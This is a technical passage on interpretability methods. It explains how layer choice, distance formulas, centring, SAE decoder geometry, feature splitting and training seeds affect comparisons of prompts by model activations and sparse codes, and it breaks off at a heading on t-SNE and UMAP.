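Most studies that compare prompts by meaning use activations from the middle layers. In early layers, the vector at each position still depends strongly on the token there, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that mid-depth layers provide particularly strong representations for other tasks, while the last layer can become overly specialised to the training objective. The Nemotron results show that middle layers are not reliably the best choice for every model, property and readout.

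Even neighbouring layers can give different results. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy scored how well clusters of mean-pooled vectors matched the correct labels for film reviews, with and without various instructions in front of the review. In the last layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the scores ranged from 87.7 to 87.9 depending on the instruction. In the layer before it, they ranged from 88.8 to 88.9. Moving by one layer changed the score about five times as much as changing the instruction did. For news articles, both changes had an effect of about 0.2 points. For toxic comments, changing the instruction had an effect of about 0.3 points, and moving by one layer about 0.1.

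A study that uses SAE codes can only read layers for which someone has trained an SAE. Jiang and colleagues read layer 50 of their model's 80 layers for this reason.

A researcher who tries all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B and reports only the one with the clearest clusters will also overstate the result, since some layers will look better than others by chance. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose the layer and another to test it, or by showing the result for every layer.

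### The distance formulas

In the table below, x and y are the activation vectors of two prompts, a and b are their codes, and A and B are the active supports of those codes. S is the covariance matrix of the point cloud, which records how much the cloud varies along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together.

| Distance | Formula | Information it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² | How much the cloud normally varies in each direction |
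| Cosine | 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | The lengths of the vectors |
| Mahalanobis | √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)) | Which directions vary most in absolute terms |
| Hamming | Number of features in exactly one of A and B | Activation strengths and the number of shared features |
| Jaccard | 1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B) | Activation strengths and the absolute size of the supports |
| L1 on codes | Σ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖ | Similarity between decoder directions |
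| L2 on codes | √Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)² | Similarity between decoder directions |

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and cosine distance depends only on the angle θ between the vectors. The two are related by

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ.

If both vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2(1 − cos θ), which is twice the cosine distance. Ranking pairs by Euclidean distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine distance once every vector is rescaled to length 1. The two orders can differ only when the vectors have different lengths.

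Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the spread of the cloud in that direction. Suppose a cloud has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. Two prompts that differ by 10 only along the first axis have a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and two that differ by 10 only along the second have a distance of 10. This scaling prevents a few highly variable directions from dominating the result, but it also amplifies directions that contain little except noise.

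The formula needs a reliable estimate of S, but few studies have enough prompts for one. For Gemma 3 27B, S has about 14.5 million distinct entries. The activations of 1,000 prompts vary in at most 999 directions, so S has no inverse and the formula needs a correction. A common correction is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction, but the distance then depends on the constant. Chen and colleagues point out a similar problem: when a study divides its prompts into many clusters and estimates a separate covariance for each, the small clusters make the estimates unstable.

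Hamming and Jaccard distances compare only which features are active. Hamming distance counts the mismatches, so it tends to make prompts with few active features look close together. Two prompts with five active features each and none in common have a Hamming distance of 10, while two prompts with 100 each and 90 in common have a distance of 20. Jaccard distance divides the number of mismatches by the number of features active in at least one of the two prompts. It ranks these pairs in the opposite order, with a distance of 1 for the first pair and 0.18 for the second. If every code has the same number of active features, as with TopK and a last-token readout, the two distances rank pairs identically.

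The number of features two codes share needs to be compared with the number expected by chance. If each code had 100 active features drawn at random from 16,384, two codes would share 0.6 features on average. Dense features raise this number regardless of what the prompts are about.

Comparing prompts by what they activate predates research with SAEs. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) measured the similarity between prompts by the overlap in the feed-forward neurons they activated, as well as by Euclidean and cosine measures. Its prompts were trained vectors rather than text, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

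L1 and L2 distances on codes also account for how strongly each feature fires. L2 gives more weight to large differences in a single feature. If one feature differs by 4, both distances are 4, but if four features each differ by 1, the L1 distance is 4 and the L2 distance is 2. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between these distances and Hamming distance, which only compares which features fire. L1 and L2 retain the strengths but are more sensitive to noise in them. In Chen and colleagues' safety detector, an L1 score outperformed a Mahalanobis baseline in five of six models, although the two methods differed in more than the distance formula.

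All four code distances treat any two features as unrelated, even if their decoder directions are almost the same. If one prompt activates a feature for dogs and another activates a feature for puppies, the codes are as far apart as they would be if the second feature were for tax law. Even two codes for the same activation vector can be far apart. In the two-dimensional example, the codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) have an L2 distance of 2.83 and a Jaccard distance of 1, although their reconstructions are identical. Measuring Euclidean distance between the reconstructions avoids this problem but loses the separation into features, which was the reason for using an SAE.

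### How the formulas can disagree

A small example shows that the formula can change which of two prompts is the nearer one. Three prompts have the following codes over six features:

a = (3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0)

b = (2, 0, 0, 4, 1, 0)

c = 3a = (9, 0, 6, 0, 3, 0)

Prompt b shares features 1 and 5 with a, but has feature 4 in place of feature 3. Prompt c has the same features as a, each three times as strong.

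| Measure | a to b | a to c | Nearer to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 4.58 | 7.48 | b |
| L1 distance | 7 | 12 | b |
| Hamming distance | 2 | 0 | c |
| Jaccard distance | 0.5 | 0 | c |
| Cosine similarity | 0.41 | 1 | c |

The L2 distance from a to b is √(1² + 2² + 4²) = √21 = 4.58, and from a to c it is √(6² + 4² + 2²) = √56 = 7.48. Two of the four features active in a or b are active in both, so the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The same features are active in a and c, so their Jaccard distance is 0. The cosine similarity between a and b is 7 / (√14 × √21) = 0.41. Between a and c it is 1, because c is 3a and so has the same direction as a.

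Which answer is more useful depends on what the activation strengths mean. If feature 1 represents anger and its strength follows how angry the text is, a mild complaint and a furious one may differ mainly in strength. L2 distance would reflect that difference, but the Hamming, Jaccard and cosine measures would not. If c's activations are larger only because its whole activation vector happens to be longer, the L2 distance reflects a difference unrelated to the content of the prompts.

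Cosine and Jaccard agree here, but weak activations affect them differently. Suppose that features 2 and 6 also fire in c, each with a strength of 0.01. The cosine similarity to a stays almost 1, but the Jaccard distance rises from 0 to 0.4 because c now has five active features and only three of them are active in a. A researcher can reduce this effect by counting a feature as active only above some minimum strength, but the choice of minimum also affects the distances.

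### Comparing prompts token by token

Pooling discards the information about which token activated which feature. Bolik and colleagues avoid this with a token-matching score, which they call average pairwise maximality (APM). For each token in prompt u, they find the token in prompt v that shares the most active features with it, and then average these highest counts over the T tokens of u:

APM(u, v) = (1/T) × Σₜ maxₗ (number of features active at both token t of u and token l of v).

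Suppose that u has two tokens with active supports {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and v has three tokens with {1, 2}, {6} and {4, 5, 7}. Each token of u shares two features with its best match in v, so APM(u, v) is 2. Starting from v, the best matches share 2, 0 and 2 features, so APM(v, u) is 1.33. The two results differ because the second token of v shares no features with any token of u. Bolik and colleagues average the two directions, which gives 1.67 here.

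A high score means that most tokens in each prompt have a good match in the other. The score also shows which tokens are responsible for the similarity. Bolik and colleagues used it to find a group of news extracts about political conferences, in which the best-matching tokens were often the host city or organisation.

Like Hamming and Jaccard distances, the score doesn't depend on activation strengths. It also doesn't depend on whether the matching tokens occur in the same order, and several tokens in one prompt can match the same token in the other. The score has no fixed maximum. Comparing u with itself gives 2.5, the average number of active features per token, so prompts with denser codes tend to score higher.

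Length still has some effect, because adding tokens to the end of v gives each token of u more chances of a good match and cannot lower APM(u, v). Bolik and colleagues limited this effect by cutting all their texts to 100 characters. The calculation is much slower than comparing pooled vectors, since two prompts of 1,000 tokens require a million comparisons instead of one.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes MaxSim, a similar score for dense vectors. MaxSim finds the highest cosine similarity between each token of one text and any token of the other, then adds up the results. Because MaxSim is a sum rather than an average, it grows with the length of the first text. The paper also uses a compromise between pooling and matching that averages the vectors in short stretches of neighbouring tokens and then matches the stretches.

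### Large norms and a shared mean

Euclidean distance between raw activations can mostly reflect differences in the vectors' norms (their lengths). Two vectors that point in the same direction are still separated by the difference between their norms. Because norms grow so much with depth, a small percentage difference in norm can be a large distance in late layers.

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* examined this effect with three kinds of prompts: meaningful ones, unrelated ones and strings of random tokens. Euclidean distances between prompts generally increased with depth for all three. The increase mainly reflected the growth in norms that all three kinds share, so seeing it in meaningful prompts alone would not show that the model gradually separates different meanings. Differences in meaning and topic became visible when the study subtracted the average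 vector of the cloud from every point (centring) and then used cosine distance.

Cosine similarity needs centring because activation vectors tend to point in a similar direction. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) notes that two randomly chosen activation vectors from the same layer often have a cosine similarity above 0.5, whereas random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity of almost zero. The usual explanation is that every vector contains the same large component, the mean μ.

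A large shared component can make different prompts look similar. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud has its mean at (10, 0) and includes the points p = (10, 1), q = (10, −1) and r = (10, 2). The raw cosine similarity is 0.980 between p and q and 0.995 between p and r, so all three prompts look nearly identical. Subtracting the mean moves the points to (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 2). The cosine similarity is then −1 between p and q, the lowest possible value, and 1 between p and r, the highest.

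The shared mean also makes mean-pooled cosine similarity depend on prompt length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* models each token vector as μ + σε, where ε is random noise with variance 1 in each of d dimensions and σ sets its size. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so longer prompts lie closer to μ and therefore to each other. For two unrelated prompts with m and n tokens, the cosine similarity is approximately

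1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n)), where c = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

With c = 1, the similarity is 0.5 for two single tokens, 0.89 for two unrelated prompts of 8 tokens, and 0.99 for two of 100 tokens. Long prompts could therefore appear more alike in content than short ones merely because they contain more tokens.

Centring removes this bias from cosine similarity, which then averages zero for unrelated prompts of any length. It does not change Euclidean distance, because it subtracts the same vector from both points. In the same model, the typical Euclidean distance is σ√(d(1/m + 1/n)), so unrelated 8-token prompts are still about 3.5 times as far apart as unrelated 100-token prompts. The model treats the tokens of a prompt as independent, but real tokens share a topic and a style. Averaging does not remove what they share, so the effect of length in real data is likely to be less regular than in the formula.

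Vectors can be rescaled in several ways. Dividing each vector by its norm removes differences in length between prompts, and works best after centring, because otherwise the shared mean still dominates. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents a few coordinates with unusually high variance from determining the distance, but the result depends on the coordinate axes. Whitening gives the cloud the same variance in every direction. Euclidean distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it, so whitening requires as many prompts as Mahalanobis distance does.

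A researcher has to determine each code's active support (its set of non-zero features) before centring the codes. Subtracting the average code turns most zeros into small negative numbers, so nearly every feature would count as non-zero.

Centred distances also depend on which prompts are used to compute the mean. Centring the twelve month prompts on their own average removes whatever they have in common, including the fact that they are all about months. Centring them on the average of ordinary text would preserve that shared content. Centring a small set on its own average also makes some similarities negative, because the centred vectors must add up to zero. With only two prompts, the cosine similarity is always −1. If all twelve month vectors have the same length after centring, the average cosine similarity between different months is exactly −1/11, or about −0.09, whatever the model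 has learned about the calendar.

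## What the sparse decomposition does to distances

Two prompts can be close together as activation vectors and far apart as codes, or the reverse. The decoder formula gives the exact relation between the two distances. This relation depends on how much the decoder directions overlap and on the part of each activation vector that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct.

### The decoder matrix and the reconstruction error

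An activation vector is the sum of its reconstruction and its reconstruction error, e:

x = W_dec z + b_dec + e

Subtracting the same equation for a second prompt, with vector x′, code z′ and error e′, removes the offset b_dec:

x − x′ = W_dec (z − z′) + (e − e′)

The first part is the difference between the two reconstructions. Its squared length is

‖x̂ − x̂′‖² = (z − z′)ᵀ W_decᵀ W_dec (z − z′)

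The matrix W_decᵀ W_dec has one row and one column per feature. If every decoder direction has length 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and every other entry is the cosine between two decoder directions. With δⱼ for the difference in feature j's activation between the two prompts, the product becomes

‖x̂ − x̂′‖² = Σⱼ δⱼ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢ δⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The first sum is the squared L2 distance between the codes. The second is zero for every pair of codes only if all the decoder directions are orthogonal, which is impossible for 16,384 features in 5,376 dimensions. At least 11,008 independent changes to the code leave the reconstruction unchanged. The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) from the two-dimensional example differ by such a change.

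Chance overlap between decoder directions has little effect on distances. If two prompts each have 100 active features at strength 1 and share none of them, the squared code distance is 200. If the decoder directions were random in 5,376 dimensions, their overlaps would typically raise or lower that figure by about 4, which changes the distance itself by about 1%. A large discrepancy requires many of the active features' directions to overlap systematically.

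When a feature of one prompt overlaps with a feature of the other, the reconstructions move closer together because the two δs have opposite signs. When two features of the same prompt overlap, the reconstructions move apart because the signs agree. For example, if the 200 directions all have a cosine of 0.05 with each other, the two effects nearly cancel and the squared distance is 190. If only features of the same prompt overlap, with the same cosine, the squared distance is 1,190. The reconstructions are then 34.5 apart, while the codes are still 14.1 apart.

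The reconstruction errors add two more terms:

‖x − x′‖² = ‖x̂ − x̂′‖² + ‖e − e′‖² + 2 (x̂ − x̂′) · (e − e′)

The reconstruction errors can be large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in the errors. If the errors average to zero, ‖e − e′‖² for two randomly chosen activation vectors would average up to 35% of the squared distance between them. The last term averages zero if the errors are unrelated to the reconstructions, but an L1 penalty makes them related. When the penalty shrinks every feature activation by 10%, the missing part points in the same direction as the reconstruction, and distances between reconstructions are 10% too short.

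By the triangle inequality, the distance between two prompts' reconstructions differs from the distance between their activations by at most ‖e − e′‖, where e and e′ are the reconstruction errors. A researcher can easily compute this bound for any pair of prompts.

Reconstructions can have large errors and still preserve the distances between activations. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a measure of how much sparse encoding changes what linear readouts can recover. Under mild conditions, this measure is zero exactly when every pair of reconstructions has the same inner product as the corresponding pair of activations, which also makes their distances equal. Rotating all the activations together would meet this condition but still produce large errors, and the language model's later layers would receive the wrong input. Reconstruction error and distance distortion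 are therefore worth measuring separately.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE uses several similar features for what could be a single one. Suppose that an SAE has one feature for "January" in dates and another for "January" in stories, and that their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.95. One prompt activates only the first feature and another activates only the second, both at strength 1. The codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the L2 distance between them is √2 = 1.41. The active supports have nothing in common, so the Jaccard distance is 1, the highest possible value. But the squared distance between the reconstructions is

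1² + 1² − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1,

and the distance is only 0.32. If each activation vector also has an error of length 0.5, with the two errors at right angles to each other and to the decoder directions, the activations themselves are √0.6 = 0.77 apart.

Code distance can also understate the difference between two prompts. If the two features' directions have a cosine of −0.95 instead of 0.95, the code distance is still 1.41, but the reconstructions are 1.97 apart. The opposed pairs among dense features are close to this case. If such a pair represents a quantity that is +1 in one prompt and −1 in another, the code distance is the same as for a switch between two unrelated features.

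The training objective can encourage splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a concept that varies in several dimensions. If the SAE uses fewer active features than the concept has dimensions, the number of decoder directions it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For a concept that varies around a circle, with one active feature at a time, 20 evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 16%. Neighbouring directions are 18° apart and have a cosine of 0.95, as in the "January" example. At strength 1, the reconstructions range from 0.31 apart for neighbours to 2 apart for opposites, but the codes for every pair of features are 1.41 apart, so they lose the order around the circle.

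Allowing more active features does not remove the incentive. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under an L1 penalty, adding a suitable extra direction lowers the loss even when the existing directions can reconstruct the concept perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, adding d₃ to the dictionary cut the L1 norm of the code from 2.8 to 2. The proof does not cover TopK or other ways of enforcing sparsity. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features for their response to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the activation on those names, so the concept was spread over many features.

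### How decoder directions are arranged in Gemma 2

The "January" example assumes a cosine of 0.95, but the effect on real prompts depends on how a trained SAE's directions are arranged. Li and colleagues looked for structure in Gemma 2 2B at three scales.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms. If the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" equals the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern", the four vectors form a parallelogram, and the shared step represents the relation between a country and its capital. They first searched the decoder directions and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of related words in an early layer, where many SAE features correspond to single tokens. These quadruplets were also far from parallelograms, apparently because of what the group calls distractor features. The direction along which the differences varied most correlated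 with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

Projecting out the distractors with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. The evidence for them therefore comes from activations rather than decoder directions. The projection is designed to separate groups the researcher has labelled, so some of the improvement would probably appear in any data. The finding about word length may matter more for comparing prompts, because it shows that a property unrelated to meaning can dominate the difference between two vectors.

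At the intermediate scale, Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They used an SAE from layer 12 with about 41 active features per token, and counted two features as co-occurring when both had an activation above 1 in the same block of 256 tokens. They then sorted the features into groups based only on co-occurrence across 50,000 documents. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third group mainly split the English features into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers.

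A classifier could predict a feature's group from its decoder direction, beating the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. That rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how strongly co-occurring features overlap, because with 16,000 features even weak overlap would be highly significant.

If features that fire together overlap, their overlap pushes the reconstructions of prompts from different regions apart. Sparse codes should therefore understate the contrast between, for example, a prompt about programming and one about a chat, relative to the contrast between two prompts about programming. The size of the effect for real prompts would have to be measured.

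At the largest scale, Li and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the decoder directions, which measure how widely the directions spread along each principal axis. Apart from centring and a constant factor, these are the non-zero eigenvalues of W_decᵀ W_dec, so they also measure how unevenly the decoder stretches differences between codes. The 100 largest eigenvalues followed a power law. Its slope was steepest in the middle of the model, at −0.47 in layer 12, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24.

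In layer 12, the slope of −0.47 makes the hundredth eigenvalue about a ninth of the first, and the effective number of dimensions across these 100 axes is about 70. In layer 0, where the slope is −0.24, the hundredth eigenvalue is about a third of the first, and the effective number is about 93. The features are spread unevenly across the axes, but no small set of axes dominates. The eigenvalues of the activations fell off more slowly, so the dictionary of features doesn't have the same overall shape as the activations it reconstructs.

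Other SAEs also have overlapping directions. If all decoder directions were at right angles, the best encoder direction for detecting a feature would be its decoder direction. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of only 0.57 between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in SAEs trained on text embeddings. The two vectors differed most for features with a close neighbour in the dictionary.

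The overlaps that code distances ignore may contain information about the language model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress records showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in each stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, because the overlap helps with reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" is part of the evidence for "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. These faded at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the training also penalised large weights. The experiment shows that overlap can be useful to a network, but not that the overlaps in Gemma arose for this reason.

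### What an adjective does to the active support

If features behaved like independent properties, adding a property to a prompt would add features and leave the existing ones unchanged. Bolik and colleagues tested this on eight models in a 2026 preprint. They put one to five compatible adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns, so that "This is a shovel" became, for example, "This is a yellow shovel". They then compared only the features active on the noun.

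In Gemma 3 270M, adding adjectives typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's active features. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth, and the first adjective usually caused the largest change. The other models, which included Gemma 3 27B, showed broadly the same trends. If the total number of active features stays the same, a 20% loss gives a Jaccard distance of 0.33 between the noun with and without its adjectives, a 50% loss gives 0.67, and a 60% loss gives 0.75. A small edit can therefore produce a large distance when the comparison uses only the last token or a single word.

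Part of the change may come from the language model, because attention brings information about "yellow" to the position of "shovel" and so changes the activation vector there. The group's expectation that a yellow shovel should keep all the features of a shovel is also an assumption, since they did not ask people how much the adjectives change the concept. TopK SAEs cannot meet this expectation, because a new feature can become active only if another drops out.

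Bolik and colleagues tested several explanations for the lost features. They ran the same kind of test on SAEs trained on synthetic vectors, which were built from known, nearly perpendicular directions. When two features were on together, the active support usually matched the union of the two separate supports with a score of 0.8 to 1, so encoders can combine features correctly when the data fit the linear picture. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, also seems insufficient to explain the losses, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost features at similar rates. Adding random decoder directions to real activations caused losses of a similar size in some layers, but the pattern across layers didn't match.

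In the main Gemma experiment, many of the lost features had been active at the noun in earlier layers. When these features disappeared, about 80% had scores near zero at the noun before thresholding and few had strongly negative scores, so some may have only just fallen below their threshold. Such losses may affect Hamming and Jaccard distances most, because these count every loss in full, whereas L1 and L2 distances weight it by how active the feature had been.

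The same preprint tested how well distances between codes recover categories people use, such as birds. It grouped words by the Jaccard distance between their sets of active features, and separately by the cosine distance between their activation vectors, then compared the groups with the human categories. The table gives the agreement at each method's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The sparse SAEs have about 10–20 active features per token, and the dense ones have about 60–150.

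| Basis of the distance | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 0.471 | 0.438 | 0.397 |
| 16,000 features, sparse | 0.398 | 0.367 | 0.385 |
| 16,000 features, dense | 0.421 | 0.466 | 0.439 |
| 262,000 features, sparse | 0.419 | 0.378 | 0.359 |
| 262,000 features, dense | 0.463 | 0.432 | 0.444 |

The choice of SAE changed the score by up to 0.1, and in two of the three models it determined whether the codes did better or worse than the raw activations. Between SAEs of the same size, the denser one always did better. Across all eight models, the raw activations did better than the codes in 31 of 35 comparisons. Taking the best layer inflates every method's score, and some of the other SAEs covered fewer layers, so small differences mean little. But the results give no evidence that switching to codes brings distances closer to human categories.

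Distances between codes partly followed the model's own distances. Within a category, Jaccard and cosine similarity at the same layer generally ranked words in a similar, but far from identical, order. The fit also seems to depend on the topic. Sun and colleagues compared prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements, and found that sparse encoding disturbed the layout of the weekday clusters least in all three models. On their scale, where 0 means an unchanged layout, weekdays scored 0.15 to 0.30 and the other two topics scored 0.40 to 0.63.

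### SAEs trained on the same data

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors. SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

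Adding more seeds reduced the number of one-off features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features still had accurate labels, so a convincing label doesn't prove that a second training run would find the same feature. For example, one feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, but the SAE it was compared with had no similar feature.

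In the preprint *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

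The two percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different models, layers and criteria. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement between SAEs, ranging from the average cosine similarity with the closest match to a strict count that requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree.

How much the features overlap between training runs also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Denser codes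 did better on the category test, however. A denser code may describe a prompt more fully and still use features that another training run wouldn't find.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Unstable features fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still damaged the reconstruction much less, so a code can contain many unstable features without being mostly noise. The seed should therefore affect Jaccard distance, which gives every active feature the same weight, more than it affects the distance between reconstructions.

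The subspaces spanned by unstable features reappeared across runs, even though the individual directions rarely did. The different SAEs seem to have divided the same region of activation space along different axes.

### Distances that survive a change of SAE

Changing an SAE's decoder directions can preserve some measures of distance between prompts and change others. Suppose one SAE has the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has them rotated to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Two prompts have the activation vectors p = (1.2, 1.6) and q = (0.8, 1.9), which both SAEs can reconstruct exactly. In the first SAE, the codes are the same as the activation vectors. In the second, they are (2, 0) for p and (2, 0.5) for q. The Euclidean distance between the codes is 0.5 in both SAEs, but the L1 distance is 0.7 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

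| Distance between p and q | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Between reconstructions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 on codes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 on codes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hamming | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.5 |

The L2 distance stays the same in this example only because each SAE's feature directions are perpendicular. In a real SAE, which has more features than dimensions, it can change too. Renumbering the features doesn't affect any of these distances, so two SAEs that learned the same features in a different order would give the same values. Splitting, merging or rotating features can change the distances.

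Distances between reconstructions depend much less on the dictionary. If two SAEs both reconstruct the activations well, their reconstructions must be close to the same vectors, even if their features differ. The distance between raw activations doesn't depend on the SAE, and the distance between an SAE's reconstructions differs from it by at most that SAE's ‖e − e′‖.

The studies of random seeds compare dictionaries, not distances between prompts, so whether a given distance result holds with a different SAE has to be checked case by case. A simple check is to recompute the distances with a second SAE and with the centred raw activations. For the twelve month prompts, each method gives 66 distances, and a rank correlation between two methods shows whether they put the pairs in a similar order. Because each prompt appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, the distances are not independent, and an ordinary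 significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. A fairer test is to shuffle the month names in one list many times and recompute the correlation each time.

For a stronger test, the second SAE should come from another source and be trained separately with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the original collection started from the same seed, so two of them could agree more than independently trained SAEs would.

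If the lists disagree, the distances between reconstructions help locate the cause. A pattern that appears in the activations but not in the reconstructions depends on something the SAE did not reconstruct. A pattern that appears in the reconstructions but not in the codes depends on the overlap between decoder directions. If only one SAE's codes show a pattern, it probably comes from the features that SAE learned.

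A pattern that appears in both SAEs but not in the raw activations is the hardest to interpret. The sparse codes may have revealed a real but small component that larger components mask in the raw distance. But both SAEs were trained with the same objective, so they could also share a bias, such as a tendency to split frequent concepts more finely than rare ones. Testing whether a linear readout of the raw activations can recover the pattern on new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

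## What clusters of prompts show

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest of the cloud. If prompts about cooking and prompts about law form separate clusters, the model's activations distinguish the two subjects without anyone having labelled the prompts. But most clustering algorithms will divide any cloud into groups, even one with no gaps. So how much a cluster shows depends on how the algorithm found it and what the same algorithm finds in data without clusters.

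### Three clustering algorithms

K-means sorts prompts into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. It places k initial centres, often on randomly chosen prompts, and assigns every prompt to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned prompts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means never increases the total squared distance from prompts to their cluster centres, but it can still stop at a poor solution. For example, four prompts might lie at the corners of a rectangle, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with a total squared distance of 4. If the centres start at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 2), k-means instead groups the bottom pair and the top pair, with a total of 9, and further steps don't reduce it. Researchers usually run k-means from several random starts and keep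 the result with the lowest total.

K-means needs coordinates that it can average. Spectral clustering needs only a similarity for each pair of prompts, so it can use Jaccard similarity, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance. Suppose that four prompts have the active supports A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {1, 2, 4}, C = {4, 5, 6} and D = {5, 6, 7}. A and B have a similarity of 2/4 = 0.5, and so do C and D. B and C have a similarity of 1/5 = 0.2, and the other pairs share nothing. The algorithm has four steps:

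1. Put the similarities between different prompts in a matrix S, and add up each row to get each prompt's total similarity to the others.
2. Compute the Laplacian matrix L = T − S, where T has those totals on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per prompt.
4. Use each prompt's entries as its new coordinates, and run k-means on them.

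The method works because vᵀLv, for any list of values v, equals the sum of Sᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all pairs. A small eigenvalue therefore means that similar prompts have similar values in its eigenvector. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and its eigenvector gives every prompt the same value, so it doesn't separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.16, and its eigenvector gives A, B, C and D the values 0.59, 0.40, −0.40 and −0.59. K-means then groups A with B and C with D, which cuts only the weak link between B and C.

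K-means and spectral clustering both put every prompt into a cluster. DBSCAN, the best-known density-based algorithm, forms clusters from crowded regions and can leave prompts out. The researcher chooses a radius ε and a minimum count m instead of a number of clusters. A prompt is a core point if at least m prompts, including itself, lie within ε of it. DBSCAN starts a cluster at a core point, adds every prompt within ε, and keeps expanding from each new core point it reaches. Prompts it never reaches count as noise. For points at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 20 on a line, with ε = 1.5 and m = 3, the core points are 2 and 11. The clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12}, and 20 is noise.

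DBSCAN's radius, ε, is hard to choose in high-dimensional spaces. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud with 5,376 dimensions, distances between points average 103.7 with a standard deviation of 1. A radius of 100 would cover about 0.01% of pairs, so DBSCAN would label almost every point as noise. A radius of 107 would cover more than 99.9% of pairs and merge everything into one cluster. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, which makes the usable range wider, but a single radius may still not suit both a tight cluster of near-identical requests and a loose cluster of essays.

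### What t-SNE and UMAP pictures can establish

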